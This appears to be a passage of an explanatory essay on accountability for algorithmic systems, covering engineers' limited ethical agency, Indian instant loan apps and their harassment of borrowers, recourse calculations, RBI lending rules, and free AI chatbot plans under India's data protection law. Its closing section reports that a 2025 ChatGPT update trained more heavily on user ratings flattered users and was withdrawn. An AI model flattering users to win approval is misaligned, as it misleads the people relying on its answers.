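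The garment workers' videos fit the theory well, since seeing the workers changed how an engineer felt about the project. But recent research suggests that many engineers already feel responsible and can do little about it. Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research, and found that they could readily identify ethical risks and describe the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority and time to introduce them. They also said that raising concerns could harm their careers. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". If that is right, introducing engineers to more tenants would make the engineers feel worse but would not help anyone recover their money.

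Engineers have an obvious reason to blame their employers. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) compares developers' accounts of their work with the classic excuses of people in large organisations, and argues that developers' marginal role as moral agents is unjustifiable. It also finds evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but have no strong professional community to scrutinise their choices. Doctors and lawyers can ask a professional body what they owe to people who aren't paying them.

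Developers may also mean something different by accountability. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), based on interviews with 17 AI developers, found that those who judged actions by their consequences typically understood accountability as quality assurance. Quality assurance alone does not meet Bovens's definition, since testing gives no outsider the power to question the team.

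### The case for dividing the work

Nobody could build a translation app if every engineer first had to study every letter users might translate. Widder and Nafus accept that having everyone do everything would be poor project management. Modular software may also be easier to repair, although they describe the evidence on its benefits as mixed. The alternatives can be very slow. Widder and Nafus cite a project with community health workers in North Carolina that met weekly for 19 months, then biweekly for six more, to create a patient intake form.

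Companies could keep their modules but assign the duties between them more clearly, one of the options Widder sets out. A contract might require the model's supplier to investigate any reported date error within ten days and the app company to answer the user. Customers could also demand a model card, a short document describing what a model is for and where it fails, and add to it as they discover new problems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while leaving the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the system. The paper explains that this is difficult because suppliers often keep what they know about risks to themselves, and some risks appear only when their components interact.

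Another weakness of contracts between companies is that the tenant is not a party to them. If the supplier ignores the ten-day limit, the app company can complain, but the tenant probably cannot. A company may also give the duty to someone with no power to carry it out. Some of Widder and Nafus's participants said their teams gave ethics paperwork to contractors. Stanford HAI describes interviews with ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues often consulted them just before a launch and did not have to make the changes the staff wanted.

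Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance roles grew rapidly. These figures are shares, so they do not show how many ethicists lost their jobs. A compliance officer might serve the tenant better than an ethicist would, provided the law requires the company to answer the tenant.

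Dividing responsibility this way assumes that whoever owns a module understands it. AI agents that write code make this less certain. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who handed the implementation to AI and reviewed the result superficially tended to produce complete work, but valid work was more closely associated with breaking the problem down, steering the AI and reviewing its output critically. People found it hard to catch label leakage, an error in which the answers end up in a model's input data and make the model look far more accurate than it is. The same pattern in detecting failures appeared in subtasks without an agent, so agents were not the only cause.

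That study measured the quality of the work, not anyone's sense of responsibility. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) concludes that agents that automate a job concentrate risk in the organisation, whereas agents that assist a worker concentrate it in the worker, who gradually hands over professional judgement. Suppose an agent writes the app's code for handling deadlines and an engineer approves it after a quick look. The contract could name that engineer as responsible, and the tenant would finally have someone to ask, but the engineer might not be able to tell her why the date was wrong.

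## Instant loan apps in India

Instant loan apps lend small sums by phone, often within minutes, to people whom Indian banks tend to turn away. Borrowers hand over personal data to get a loan, and some lenders have used that data to shame those who paid late. Yet many borrowers in a 2022 interview study felt grateful to the apps and blamed themselves when things went wrong. Their dependence on the apps could explain the lack of redress, regardless of how developers view them, because companies face little pressure to fix problems that borrowers don't complain about.

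### From phone data to a lending decision

*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, by Divya Ramesh and three colleagues, describes apps that connect borrowers with non-bank lenders, companies that lend without a banking licence. The loans range from Rs 500 (about $7) to Rs 500,000 and last from 15 days to six months. Many applicants have almost no formal credit history, so lenders supplement credit scores with "alternative data" from applicants' phones.

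According to the apps' privacy policies, this data includes reference contacts, location, the phone's model and memory, the mobile network and text messages about money. The companies keep their models secret, but their general method can be reconstructed. Suppose an applicant lets the app read her messages. The software picks out texts from banks and billers and extracts the date and amount of each payment. It counts the months in which a salary arrived, the bills she paid on time and the loans she is still repaying. It might add her phone's model as a rough sign of income. A model trained on earlier borrowers' repayments then estimates how likely she is to default, and the app approves her if the estimate is low enough. Because the software looks for salaries in bank texts, a cook paid in cash would appear to have no income.

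Some borrowers tried to influence what the apps recorded. One woman borrowed through her husband's phone because she guessed that his salary and credit cards would get a larger loan. A participant with dark skin talked about using a photo app to lighten their face for the apps' facial checks: "If they are grand thieves, we are petty thieves."

Lenders also used the contact list after a borrower fell behind. Ramesh and colleagues report that predatory lenders analysed contact lists to work out who was close to a borrower, sometimes wrongly, and then harassed those people. A lender with no gold or property to seize could threaten the borrower's reputation instead. One participant had thought of her information as collateral when she applied. She said people pledge papers for a home loan and gold for a gold loan, and "digitally we have to pledge all our information".

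A lender who messages a borrower's relatives knows that she is a person with a family and a reputation to lose, and knowing more about her only makes the lender better at hurting her. Critics who say that companies treat users as data subjects usually have a different problem in mind, like that of the translation company, which never noticed the tenant because she was only a row in its log.

### Twenty-nine borrowers

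Ramesh and colleagues interviewed 16 men and 13 women, mainly from the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, by phone and video. The interviews lasted 55 minutes on average. Nineteen participants had low or lower-middle incomes and ten had middle incomes. The participants included tailors, drivers, carpenters and restaurant staff, and all 29 had lost a significant part of their income during the pandemic.

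The alternatives help explain their gratitude. Banks required documents that several participants did not have, and sometimes a guarantor. Relatives refused to lend, or gave humiliating advice along with the money. One participant had borrowed Rs 2,000 from a local moneylender, who charged Rs 500 in interest for a month and used harassment to demand repayment. An app then offered three months to repay and charged Rs 300. Another participant got her money in five minutes. Several compared the apps to a friend in need.

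But the loans were expensive. The apps often deducted fees of 20–25% before paying out the loan. At 25%, someone who borrows Rs 5,000 receives Rs 3,750 and still owes Rs 5,000, so the fee is a third of what they receive. The apps also charged interest of 15–35% and penalties for late payment. One man accepted high fees partly because they helped the company pay its staff.

Participants felt they owed the lenders more than money. They believed someone who took a loan during hard times had to accept its terms, though few could recall them. Many treated requests for data as a test of honesty. "If I have an intention to cheat then I should be scared," one said. On this view, a borrower who refused access to her photos would be admitting that she might not repay.

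Some borrowers suffered serious abuse over debts as small as Rs 2,000. Lenders called them repeatedly, threatened legal action, visited their homes and sent their details to people they knew. One man lost friends and his job after a lender circulated his photograph, and he attempted suicide. Participants knew about such risks, yet very few criticised the platforms. One survivor of abuse regretted not thinking about how to repay in difficult times. Another woman was sure she was creditworthy, but when an app rejected her without explanation, she assumed she had made a typing mistake. People who felt ashamed were less likely to tell anyone, so their friends could not learn from what had happened.

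The sample may overstate users' gratitude. Several participants were delighted to take part because they hoped the research would convey their thanks to the loan companies. The researchers also acknowledge that the lead author's name and dialect revealed caste and class privilege, which may have influenced the answers. The study does not report how many of the 29 participants suffered abuse, so it cannot show how common abuse was.

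### When nobody demands an account

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that questions the company, but these borrowers did not think they had the right to ask questions. Publishing the scoring model would have done little for them. A woman who thinks she was refused because she mistyped her details has no reason to request an explanation, and a man will not ask what happened to his phone contacts if he thinks an honest borrower has nothing to hide.

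Borrowers had several apps to choose from. One participant had loans from four of them at once, so leaving any single lender would have been easy. But borrowers could not give up quick credit without documents, so competition might have rewarded the fastest app rather than the one that treated late payers decently.

A borrower can reasonably be grateful for the loan if the moneylender also harasses people and charges more, since the app may then be the better choice. But she can still have a good case against a lender who humiliates her in front of her family. Ramesh and colleagues argue that self-blame releases the platforms from accountability. That is true of accountability to the borrower herself, but a regulator, a court or a newspaper can demand an account on her behalf. Ramesh and colleagues also point out that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, had paid these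 platforms little attention until December 2020.

### The researchers' four proposals

Ramesh and colleagues think audits and explanations will achieve little while the relationship between borrowers and platforms stays so unequal, so they want to change that relationship. They propose wider education about AI, so that people learn to doubt it and even test it. They add that designers usually worry about users trusting AI too little, but should plan for people who trust it too much.

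They also propose spaces where borrowers can compare experiences anonymously and make demands together. One of their models is Turkopticon, which gives online pieceworkers some power over the people who hire them. This proposal comes closest to creating a forum. A borrower who blames herself for abusive calls might think differently after reading that 200 other people got the same calls from the same number. A consumer group could also bring a complaint to a regulator more easily with 200 accounts than with one.

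The other two proposals concern the people who build the systems. One is for designers to work with communities to decide which harms to measure, because participants worried less about algorithmic bias than about leaks, gossip and damaged reputations. The other is for practitioners to reflect critically on their own work. Here the researchers mostly raise questions they admit they do not have answers to, such as what accountability can mean when predatory lenders build apps from freely available machine learning tools. Reflection seems the weakest of the four proposals, since the lenders who do the most harm are the least likely to try it.

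### Computing a way to get approved

Borrowers whom an app rejects have a different problem, which machine learning researchers have turned into mathematics. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model and a the changes she makes. The task is to:

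minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes she can make. For example, she can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and she cannot choose her age. The cost is zero if she changes nothing, and larger changes never cost less than smaller ones.

Suppose an app calculates a score as 2 × months of salary credits + on-time bills − 3 × open loans, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with three months of salary credits, four on-time bills and one open loan scores 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, so the app rejects her. She has several possible changes:

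| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Close the open loan | 10 | Approved |
| One more month of salary | 9 | Rejected |
| One more month of salary and one more on-time bill | 10 | Approved |
| Three more on-time bills | 10 | Approved |

The easiest successful change depends on her circumstances. If she has savings, she can close the loan today. If she has a steady job, she can wait for next month's salary, pay one more bill on time and leave the loan open. If she has just lost her job, another month of salary is not in A(x), and she must close the loan or pay three more bills on time. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring a change's difficulty by how far a person would have to move relative to the rest of the population, because a change that looks small in rupees may be very hard for most people.

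Their method works for linear models, which add up weighted features as this score does. In their experiments, standard optimisation software took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change that would get an applicant approved, or to prove that none existed. An auditor can therefore run the calculation for thousands of people and find those whom a model would reject whatever they did. A lender could also send each rejected applicant a list of changes that would get her approved. American lenders already have to give the main reason for refusing credit, but an applicant given a reason such as "too much debt" does not learn how much to repay.

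### Invented contacts and harassed borrowers

The calculation assumes that the model stays the same. If the lender raises the cut-off to 12 while the applicant is closing her loan, her new score of 10 is no longer enough. Even if the model doesn't change, the calculation guarantees only that she will be approved, not that her finances will improve. She could repay the open loan with money borrowed from a friend. The app would then count no open loans, but she would owe as much as before. One borrower in the interview study had borrowed from friends to repay an app, then from another app to repay a friend.

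The method gives worse advice if the model counts contacts. Suppose the lender adds one point for every 100 contacts and raises the cut-off to 13. With 300 contacts, our applicant scores 10. If A(x) includes adding contacts, the easiest way for her to reach the cut-off is probably to type in 300 invented names, which does not make her any more likely to repay. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model offers everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can change and does not give everybody the same answer, conditions that even this absurd model could meet.

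The lender could rule out the trick by treating the contact list as fixed. Our applicant could then reach 13 by closing her loan. Someone with the same financial record but only 100 contacts would reach 11 by doing the same, and would need two more points because she knows fewer people. The calculation can't show whether a lender should count an applicant's friends at all.

The method cannot help a borrower who is already facing harassment. The app has already approved her, so the smallest change that would get her approved is no change. She needs the lender to stop calling her relatives and to compensate her, but the features in x do not include the lender's behaviour.

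### What the Reserve Bank required

The RBI issued guidelines on digital lending in 2022. In May 2025 it combined earlier circulars and guidelines into a single set of Directions and added new duties (AZB & Partners, *RBI (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025*, 2025). The Directions apply to digital lending by regulated lenders such as banks and non-bank finance companies (Nishith Desai Associates, *India's New Digital Lending Law*, 2025).

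The rule on phone data may be the most important one for borrowers. According to Mondaq's *Rewriting the rules of digital lending*, the Directions prohibit access to phone resources such as contacts and call logs, except for one-time access for identity checks. A lender that complies cannot count an applicant's contacts or copy the list to use against her later. But this rule does not prevent the lender from asking for a few referees and harassing them.

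The RBI's draft *Regional Rural Banks – Credit Facilities* directions (2025) set out similar rules in detail. Borrowers could refuse particular uses of their data, withdraw consent and have data deleted. They would also have at least a day to cancel a loan without penalty, though the bank could keep a reasonable processing fee. The list of phone resources that apps could not access includes files, media, contacts, call logs and telephony functions, and ends with "etc." It does not include text messages, so it is unclear whether an app could keep reading salary alerts.

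The RBI's *Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities* directions (2025) make non-bank lenders "fully responsible and liable" for what their app partners do. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because a borrower can hold the lender responsible without working out which company in the chain wronged her. The directions also ban automatic increases in credit limits unless the borrower explicitly asks for one. Ramesh and colleagues found apps that "unlocked" higher limits like levels in a game, which led some participants to borrow more than they could repay. The ban might do little to prevent this if tapping "unlock" counts as an explicit request.

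The RBI also set up a public directory of lending apps so that borrowers can check whether an app works with the lender it names. But the RBI (2025) publishes what lenders submit without validating it, so a listing does not mean that the RBI has approved the app.

Rules on debt collection took longer. According to the RBI's announcement of its draft rules (2026), its detailed instructions on recovery agents still covered only commercial banks and housing finance companies in early 2026. Non-bank lenders did have some instructions, however. After two rounds of drafts, the RBI (2026) issued final rules on 6 August for nine types of regulated lender, effective 1 January 2027.

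The version for non-bank lenders, the RBI's *Non-Banking Financial Companies – Responsible Business Conduct* amendment (2026), bans much of what borrowers described in the interviews. Collectors may discuss a debt only with the borrower or a guarantor. They may not harass relatives, friends, referees or co-workers, post a borrower's details on social media or make threatening calls. They must normally call and visit only between 8 am and 7 pm. Lenders must record calls with borrowers and keep the recordings for six months. They may not set targets or bonuses that encourage harsh methods.

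Lenders may lock a borrower's phone only to recover a loan that paid for that phone. They cannot restrict the phone until the loan is 30 days overdue, and they can never block incoming calls or emergency features. A lender that wrongly locks a phone must pay Rs 250 an hour, up to the amount of the loan. The rules set no such rate for harassment, but each lender must write its own policy on compensating borrowers and guarantors for losses from improper collection.

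A friend who gets an abusive call about someone else's debt is in a weaker position than the borrower. The lender has broken the rules by harassing the friend, but its compensation policy does not have to cover friends. The lender also does not have to record calls to friends, so the friend may struggle to prove what the collector said.

### The ombudsman's figures

Borrowers can take an unresolved complaint about a regulated lender to the RBI's ombudsman. Under the scheme in force since July 2026, they must first complain to the lender and allow 30 days for a reply, after which they have 90 days to go to the ombudsman, according to Bandhan Bank's *Salient Features of the Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, 2026* (2026). The ombudsman can award up to Rs 3 million for proven financial loss and up to another Rs 300,000 for harassment, mental anguish, time and expenses, as Sen reported in *RBI Ombudsman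 Scheme allows compensation of up to Rs 33 lakh* (2026). Even a small part of the Rs 300,000 would far exceed many app loans.

The ombudsman's offices received 367,855 complaints in the financial year 2025–26, up 24% on the year before, according to Business Standard's *Banks account for 79% of RBI Ombudsman complaints; NBFC grievances rise* (2026). Complaints against non-bank finance companies rose by almost 44% to 62,962. Total complaints had grown by less than 1% the previous year, according to Outlook Money's *RBI Ombudsman disposal falls to 93% in FY25*.

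Nearly 43% of the complaints that the offices closed were non-maintainable, meaning that the scheme could not take them up, according to IANS's *Complaints against NBFCs jump 43.54 per cent in FY 26* (2026). Business Standard reports that about 48% of the rest ended in a settlement, conciliation or mediation and 45% were rejected, mainly because the offices found no fault in the service. Together, these figures mean that about 28 of every 100 closed complaints led to some kind of agreement.

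These figures cover all regulated lenders, and most of the complaints were about banks. They do not separate apps from branches, or harassment from disputed fees. The 44% rise could mean that non-bank lenders treated people worse, that they had more customers, or that more customers knew where to complain. The last would be welcome, because borrowers in the interviews blamed themselves, and people who do so are missing from the ombudsman's statistics.

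### Whether the law changed conduct

The RBI's rules apply whatever developers and managers think of borrowers. A developer who despises late payers must still keep the app out of their contact lists, and a manager with the same view must still answer for the recovery agency. This is an advantage over proposals that rely on developers' reflection. But there is little evidence yet that conduct has changed. The complaint figures stop in March 2026, before the new ombudsman scheme began and well before the new collection rules apply. The interview study also did not ask developers about their attitudes, so nobody can show that those stayed the same while the law changed.

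A useful test would compare harassment complaints per thousand overdue loans before and after 1 January 2027, with separate figures for apps. Researchers would also need to survey borrowers, because complaints could fall if more people were harassed without reporting it.

Borrowers' dependence on lenders will remain an obstacle to remedies that require a complaint. A borrower who thinks she deserved the collectors' calls is unlikely to seek an award of Rs 300,000. The ban on reading contacts and the limits on collectors' bonuses could protect her even if she does not complain, provided that the RBI checks whether lenders comply. These rules would not protect her from lenders that the RBI does not supervise. Some participants in the interview study had paid high fees to lenders they knew nothing about, and others had lost money to fake apps. The ombudsman scheme covers only regulated companies,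 so victims of fake apps cannot use it to recover their money.

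## Free AI subscriptions in India

In the second half of 2025, Perplexity, Google and OpenAI offered hundreds of millions of Indians free access to a paid chatbot plan. Critics described this as an exchange of AI for data, though ChatGPT users, at least, could stop OpenAI from training on their conversations and still keep the free plan. Users had a harder problem if a chatbot answer cost them money. India's new data protection law will not help much with that, and most of it does not apply until May 2027.

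### Three offers

Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, went first. In July 2025 the phone company Airtel began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, according to The Leaflet's *"Free AI" for data* (2025). Google and OpenAI followed in November. Reuters' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* gives the terms and the usual prices:

| Company | Plan | Who could get it | Free for | Usual price |
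|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Perplexity Pro | Airtel customers | 12 months | $200 a year |
| Google | Gemini AI Pro | 500 million Reliance Jio customers | 18 months | $400 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Go | Everyone in India | 12 months | $54 a year |

ChatGPT Go allows more messages, images and file uploads than the ordinary free version. New users had to add a payment method even though they would pay nothing for a year, and OpenAI kept the right to end the promotion at any time, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025).

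According to estimates that the market research firm Sensor Tower compiled for Reuters, 73 million people in India were using ChatGPT every day by December 2025, more than twice as many as in the United States. The Indian figure was up 607% in a year, which implies about 10 million daily users in December 2024. ChatGPT's free year had begun only about five weeks before the December 2025 estimate, so it cannot account for all of that growth. Gemini's growth is a better guide to the effect of a free offer because it is measured from the offer's launch. The offer was open to 500 million people, and Gemini's daily users in India rose by 15% to 17 million, an increase of just over two million. Perplexity's offer may have had a larger effect, since India's share of its daily users worldwide went from 7% to more than a third in a year.

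### Advertisements and automatic renewal

In August 2026, before the first free year was over, OpenAI brought advertisements to the Free and Go plans in India, so even people who pay full price for Go see them. The ads appear below ChatGPT's responses, and people on more expensive plans, such as Plus and Pro, do not see them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI is bringing ads to ChatGPT in India* (2026).

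Gupta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that OpenAI said advertisers would not have access to users' chats, memories or personal details, and that no ads would appear alongside topics such as health and politics. OpenAI could still use what it knows about someone to choose their ads. Users can control ad personalisation, clear their advertising data, and hide or report ads.

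The first free years ended on 4 November 2026. The plan then renews at Rs 399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Users who forgot they had added a card a year earlier might learn of the renewal from a bank statement.

Kanchwala reported in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that OpenAI offered certain subscribers a price of Rs 99 a month for three months when they went to cancel. The offer could appear after they filled in a survey, cited the price and chose Gemini as their alternative. This is some evidence that companies respond more when users can go elsewhere, but a discount is little use to someone whose complaint is about a wrong answer.

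### What users give, and how to stop

OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to the OpenAI help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It is off by default for the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, and for developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software. The page does not list Go in either group, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Go promotion India* says that OpenAI may use Go conversations and that users can opt out at any time, as with the other individual plans.

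To opt out, a user opens Settings from her profile, goes to Data Controls and turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Voice conversations have a separate control. The change applies only to new conversations, so a user who joined in November and opted out in March would already have supplied four months of chats.

An individual on the Pro plan has to find the same opt-out setting as someone on the free plan, whereas a company on a business plan is opted out by default. If OpenAI collected data only in exchange for free service, individuals who pay should not have to opt out. OpenAI instead treats individuals and organisations differently, perhaps because organisations have secrets to protect and lawyers who read the terms.

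Opting out is also free. Anees Hassan, a PhD student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that he used the free ChatGPT and Gemini plans for three hours a day, partly to find citations and refine his writing. He worried about data harvesting and had opted out of training. But most users probably never look for the setting, so the default applies to most conversations.

According to The Leaflet, Perplexity's terms allow it to collect users' queries to improve its services, and it also passes prompts to other companies' models. The article raised the concern that the data would be used for training.

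### When an answer causes a loss

Suppose a shopkeeper in Patna asks ChatGPT when her tax return is due. It gives her the wrong date, so she files late and has to pay a Rs 5,000 penalty.

OpenAI lets subscribers request a refund if they think it has charged them incorrectly, but it has charged her nothing. She can opt out of having her future conversations used for training, and she can give the answer a thumbs-down, which might influence a later version. Neither would recover the Rs 5,000 penalty. For that, she would have to bring an ordinary legal claim against a company based in San Francisco, which would probably cost her more than the penalty.

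Like the tenant with the mistranslated letter, she has some control over her data and no easy way to get her money back.

### Why the companies gave the plans away

Five AI analysts told Reuters that the offers would help the companies obtain training data. Indians often mix languages and dialects in a single conversation, and existing datasets contain little of this. One of the five, Sagar Vishnoi of the think tank Future Shift Labs, said free plans filled gaps in the data on how people in the region behave.

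OpenAI gave a different reason. Its India executive, Pragya Misra, spoke of an "India-first commitment" and of making the tools more accessible. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company wanted to help more Indians benefit from advanced AI, according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Go 1-Year Free Access Rolls Out In India*. None of the three companies answered questions from Reuters or the BBC, so the analysts inferred a motive from what the companies stood to gain.

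OpenAI's own policy confirms that it trains on conversations, but this does not prove that it gave away ChatGPT Go to collect them, because the ordinary free version supplied conversations too. Go's higher limits would have produced more of them. However, a company that mainly wanted data could have made training a condition of the offer, and OpenAI did not. It did require a payment method, which isn't needed to train a model but makes it easier to charge users a year later.

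That detail fits a third explanation, that the companies wanted customers. Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said in the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* that the plan was to get Indians "hooked on to generative AI before asking them to pay". He thought even 5% of free users would be a significant number of subscribers. At the old price of Go, 5% of 73 million people, or 3.65 million, would pay nearly $200 million a year. Reliance had shown that this could work in India. Its phone company attracted customers in 2016 with months of free calls and data, and now has more than 500 million customers. The offers also let each company compete with the other two, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT Go is now free in India* described the zero price as an attempt to edge out rivals.

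The companies may well have wanted both data and customers, as Pathak believed. A company that wants only the shopkeeper's sentences has no reason to care about her tax penalty as long as she keeps typing. If it also hopes she will subscribe, it has some reason to keep her happy, but perhaps not enough to spend Rs 5,000 on doing so when the plan costs Rs 399 a month.

### The case for the offers

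A year of Go at the normal price would have cost Rs 4,788. Hassan had found the ordinary free version inadequate because he kept reaching its limits. People in other countries paid for the plans that Indians were offered free, and Go included access to GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. In contrast, respondents in the 2021 interview study complained that Indians got cheap or free products of a low standard.

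Users also had choices that the sanitation workers with trackers did not. They could ignore the offer, opt out of training or cancel. Prasanto K Roy, a technology writer in Delhi, told the BBC that most people had always been willing to give up data for convenience or something free. He expected regulation would have to increase, but wanted it to be light-touch until the extent of the harm became clearer.

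Training on Indian conversations may also benefit Indians. A model trained on little mixed Hindi and English will work poorly for people who write that way, and excluding their conversations from training would leave the problem in place. This may be the best argument for the default, but it depends on benefits to people who have made no bargain with OpenAI.

### Viljoen's objection to individual bargains

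In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people with certain features behave, rather than to learn about the person who supplies it. They can then apply what they learn to anyone who shares those features, so one person's data can affect other people.

Collecting a user's data creates a vertical relation between her and the company, and horizontal relations between her and everyone else about whom the company can now draw conclusions. Data law mostly deals with the vertical relation, as do the main proposals for reforming it, which would give people either more control over their data or a share of the money. Viljoen thinks neither reform can represent the interests of the other people affected, because they are not part of the agreement between the user and the company.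 She therefore wants democratic institutions to decide what data companies may collect and what they may use it for. She thinks using one person's data to draw conclusions about others is wrong when it creates or worsens inequality, but that it can also do a lot of good.

Language data is a good test of the argument. Suppose the shopkeeper is one of 200,000 people who talk to ChatGPT in a mixture of Hindi and Bhojpuri, a language of eastern India. If she opts out, the model can still learn the mixture from the other 199,999. She and a neighbour who first tries ChatGPT next year will both get almost the same improvement as if she had contributed. If half of the 200,000 opt out, the model may get worse for everyone, including those who were happy to share.

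Harm can spread in the same way. Once a model handles the mixture well, a police force could use it to scan private messages, or a lender could use it to guess an applicant's home district from his phrasing. The shopkeeper's brother may never have opened ChatGPT, but he is exposed to both uses and has no setting to switch off. Neither paying each contributor Rs 100 nor giving his sister a better consent form would help him.

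The people who supply the data may not be typical, either. Most Indian internet users are under 24, according to the BBC. A model trained on students' Bhojpuri could misinterpret a 70-year-old farmer's.

Viljoen is right that individual consent leaves much unsettled, but it still matters for information that identifies a particular person. If the shopkeeper types in her medical history, opting out protects her whatever the other 199,999 do. Viljoen's remedy is also harder to implement than an opt-out switch, because it is unclear who could decide for everyone who speaks Bhojpuri. An elected government has the best claim, but it also employs the police who might want to scan the messages. The Tattle workshops, where contributors made some choices about a dataset together, involved only 23 people.

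### Consent under India's data protection law

India's personal data law takes the individual approach that Viljoen criticises. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) uses "data principal" and "data fiduciary" for roughly what European law calls the data subject and the controller. The Act also covers processing abroad by companies that offer services to people in India, so OpenAI cannot avoid it by keeping its servers elsewhere.

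Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with "a clear affirmative action". It covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In one of the Act's examples, a user of a telemedicine app agrees to share her phone contacts, but that agreement does not count because the app does not need them. Companies must let users read the request in English or any language listed in the constitution's Eighth Schedule.

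A training setting that is on by default looks hard to reconcile with the requirement for a clear affirmative action. A company might reply that the user took that action when she signed up after reading a notice about training. It might also rely on section 7(a), which allows a company to use data that someone has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, unless she has indicated that she does not consent. The Act's examples are a pharmacy that sends a customer her receipt and a broker who looks for a flat for a client. Both people had asked for the service they received, but the shopkeeper asked only for a tax date and did not ask the company to improve its model.

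Under the Act, a user can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. The company must then stop processing the user's data within a reasonable time and erase them, unless a law requires otherwise. But processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful, and the Act has no rule about models already trained on the user's conversations. If people consented before the law takes effect, companies must send them a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable and can continue processing their data until they withdraw consent. People who accepted the free offers in 2025 may therefore see no change unless they withdraw consent.

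### A board without members

The law takes effect in three stages:

- **13 November 2025:** the definitions and the provisions that create the Data Protection Board of India, which is to hear complaints.
- **13 November 2026:** the registration of "consent managers", services through which people will be able to give and withdraw consent.
- **13 May 2027:** almost everything else, including the consent rules, the rights to access, correction and erasure, the companies' duties, and the Board's power to investigate complaints and impose penalties.

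The government published the detailed rules in November 2025. The rule on how people exercise their rights also takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 14*. The first free years of ChatGPT Go therefore ended six months before their users had any of these rights. Google's 18-month offer will begin to expire at about the time the rights start.

The Board may not be ready for them. The government invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Verma (2026) noted in *DPDP Dilemma* that since 13 November companies have been able to apply to the Board to become consent managers.

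The vacancies have already affected at least one complaint. The law firm Khurana and Khurana describes a case about changes to a social networking site's data protection procedures. The Madhya Pradesh High Court told the petitioner to take the grievance to the Board and asked the Board for a reasoned order. The Board, which is the forum in Bovens's terms, had no members to hear the grievance.

### Grievances and users' duties

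Once the rights take effect, every company must provide a "readily available" way to raise grievances, which people must use before they go to the Board. Companies will have ninety days to respond to requests for access, correction or erasure, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The European deadline is normally one month.

A grievance must concern the company's obligations over personal data. The shopkeeper could complain that OpenAI ignored her request to erase a conversation. She could not complain this way about the wrong tax date, because that error does not breach the rules on her data. The Act also gives her no general right to have a person review an automated decision. European law provides that right in some cases.

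Unusually, the Act imposes duties on the people it protects. They must not impersonate anyone when they provide data, hide material information when applying for official documents, or supply unverifiable information when they ask for a correction. They also must not register a "false or frivolous" grievance. They can be fined up to Rs 10,000 for a breach, about the price of two years of ChatGPT Go, and the Board can separately order a frivolous complainant to pay costs. The company must meet its obligations even if a user breaches these duties.

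A rule against frivolous complaints could save a small regulator a lot of time. But someone who is unsure whether she has a case might read about the Rs 10,000 penalty and decide not to complain. The borrowers who blamed themselves when a loan app rejected or harassed them would be especially easy to deter.

### No compensation for individuals

The penalties for companies are much larger. If the Board finds a breach significant, it can fine a company up to Rs 2.5 billion for failing to take reasonable security precautions, and up to Rs 500 million for most other breaches. All of this money goes to the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account, and the Act doesn't entitle the person whose data the company misused to any of it. The Board can direct the two sides to try mediation, which might end in a payment, but only if the company agrees to one.

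The Act also bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Board has the power to decide. This could stop someone from suing over a misuse of data, but it should not stop the shopkeeper from suing over her tax penalty, since the Board has no power over wrong answers.

An older Indian law, section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000, makes companies pay damages if their negligence in securing sensitive personal data causes someone a loss. The new Act repeals that section on 13 May 2027, the day its own rights begin. A user who loses money because a company's negligence exposed her bank details in April 2027 can claim damages under the old law. If the same thing happens in June, she can complain to the Board, but the government will keep the fine.

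## The ChatGPT update trained on users' ratings

The shopkeeper in Patna who got a wrong tax date from ChatGPT could give the answer a thumbs-down. OpenAI trains its models partly on such ratings, and in April 2025 it gave them more influence over GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI started withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The update reached users in both rich and poor countries, so the episode shows that, in any market, developers can optimize for the data users leave behind instead of users' interests.

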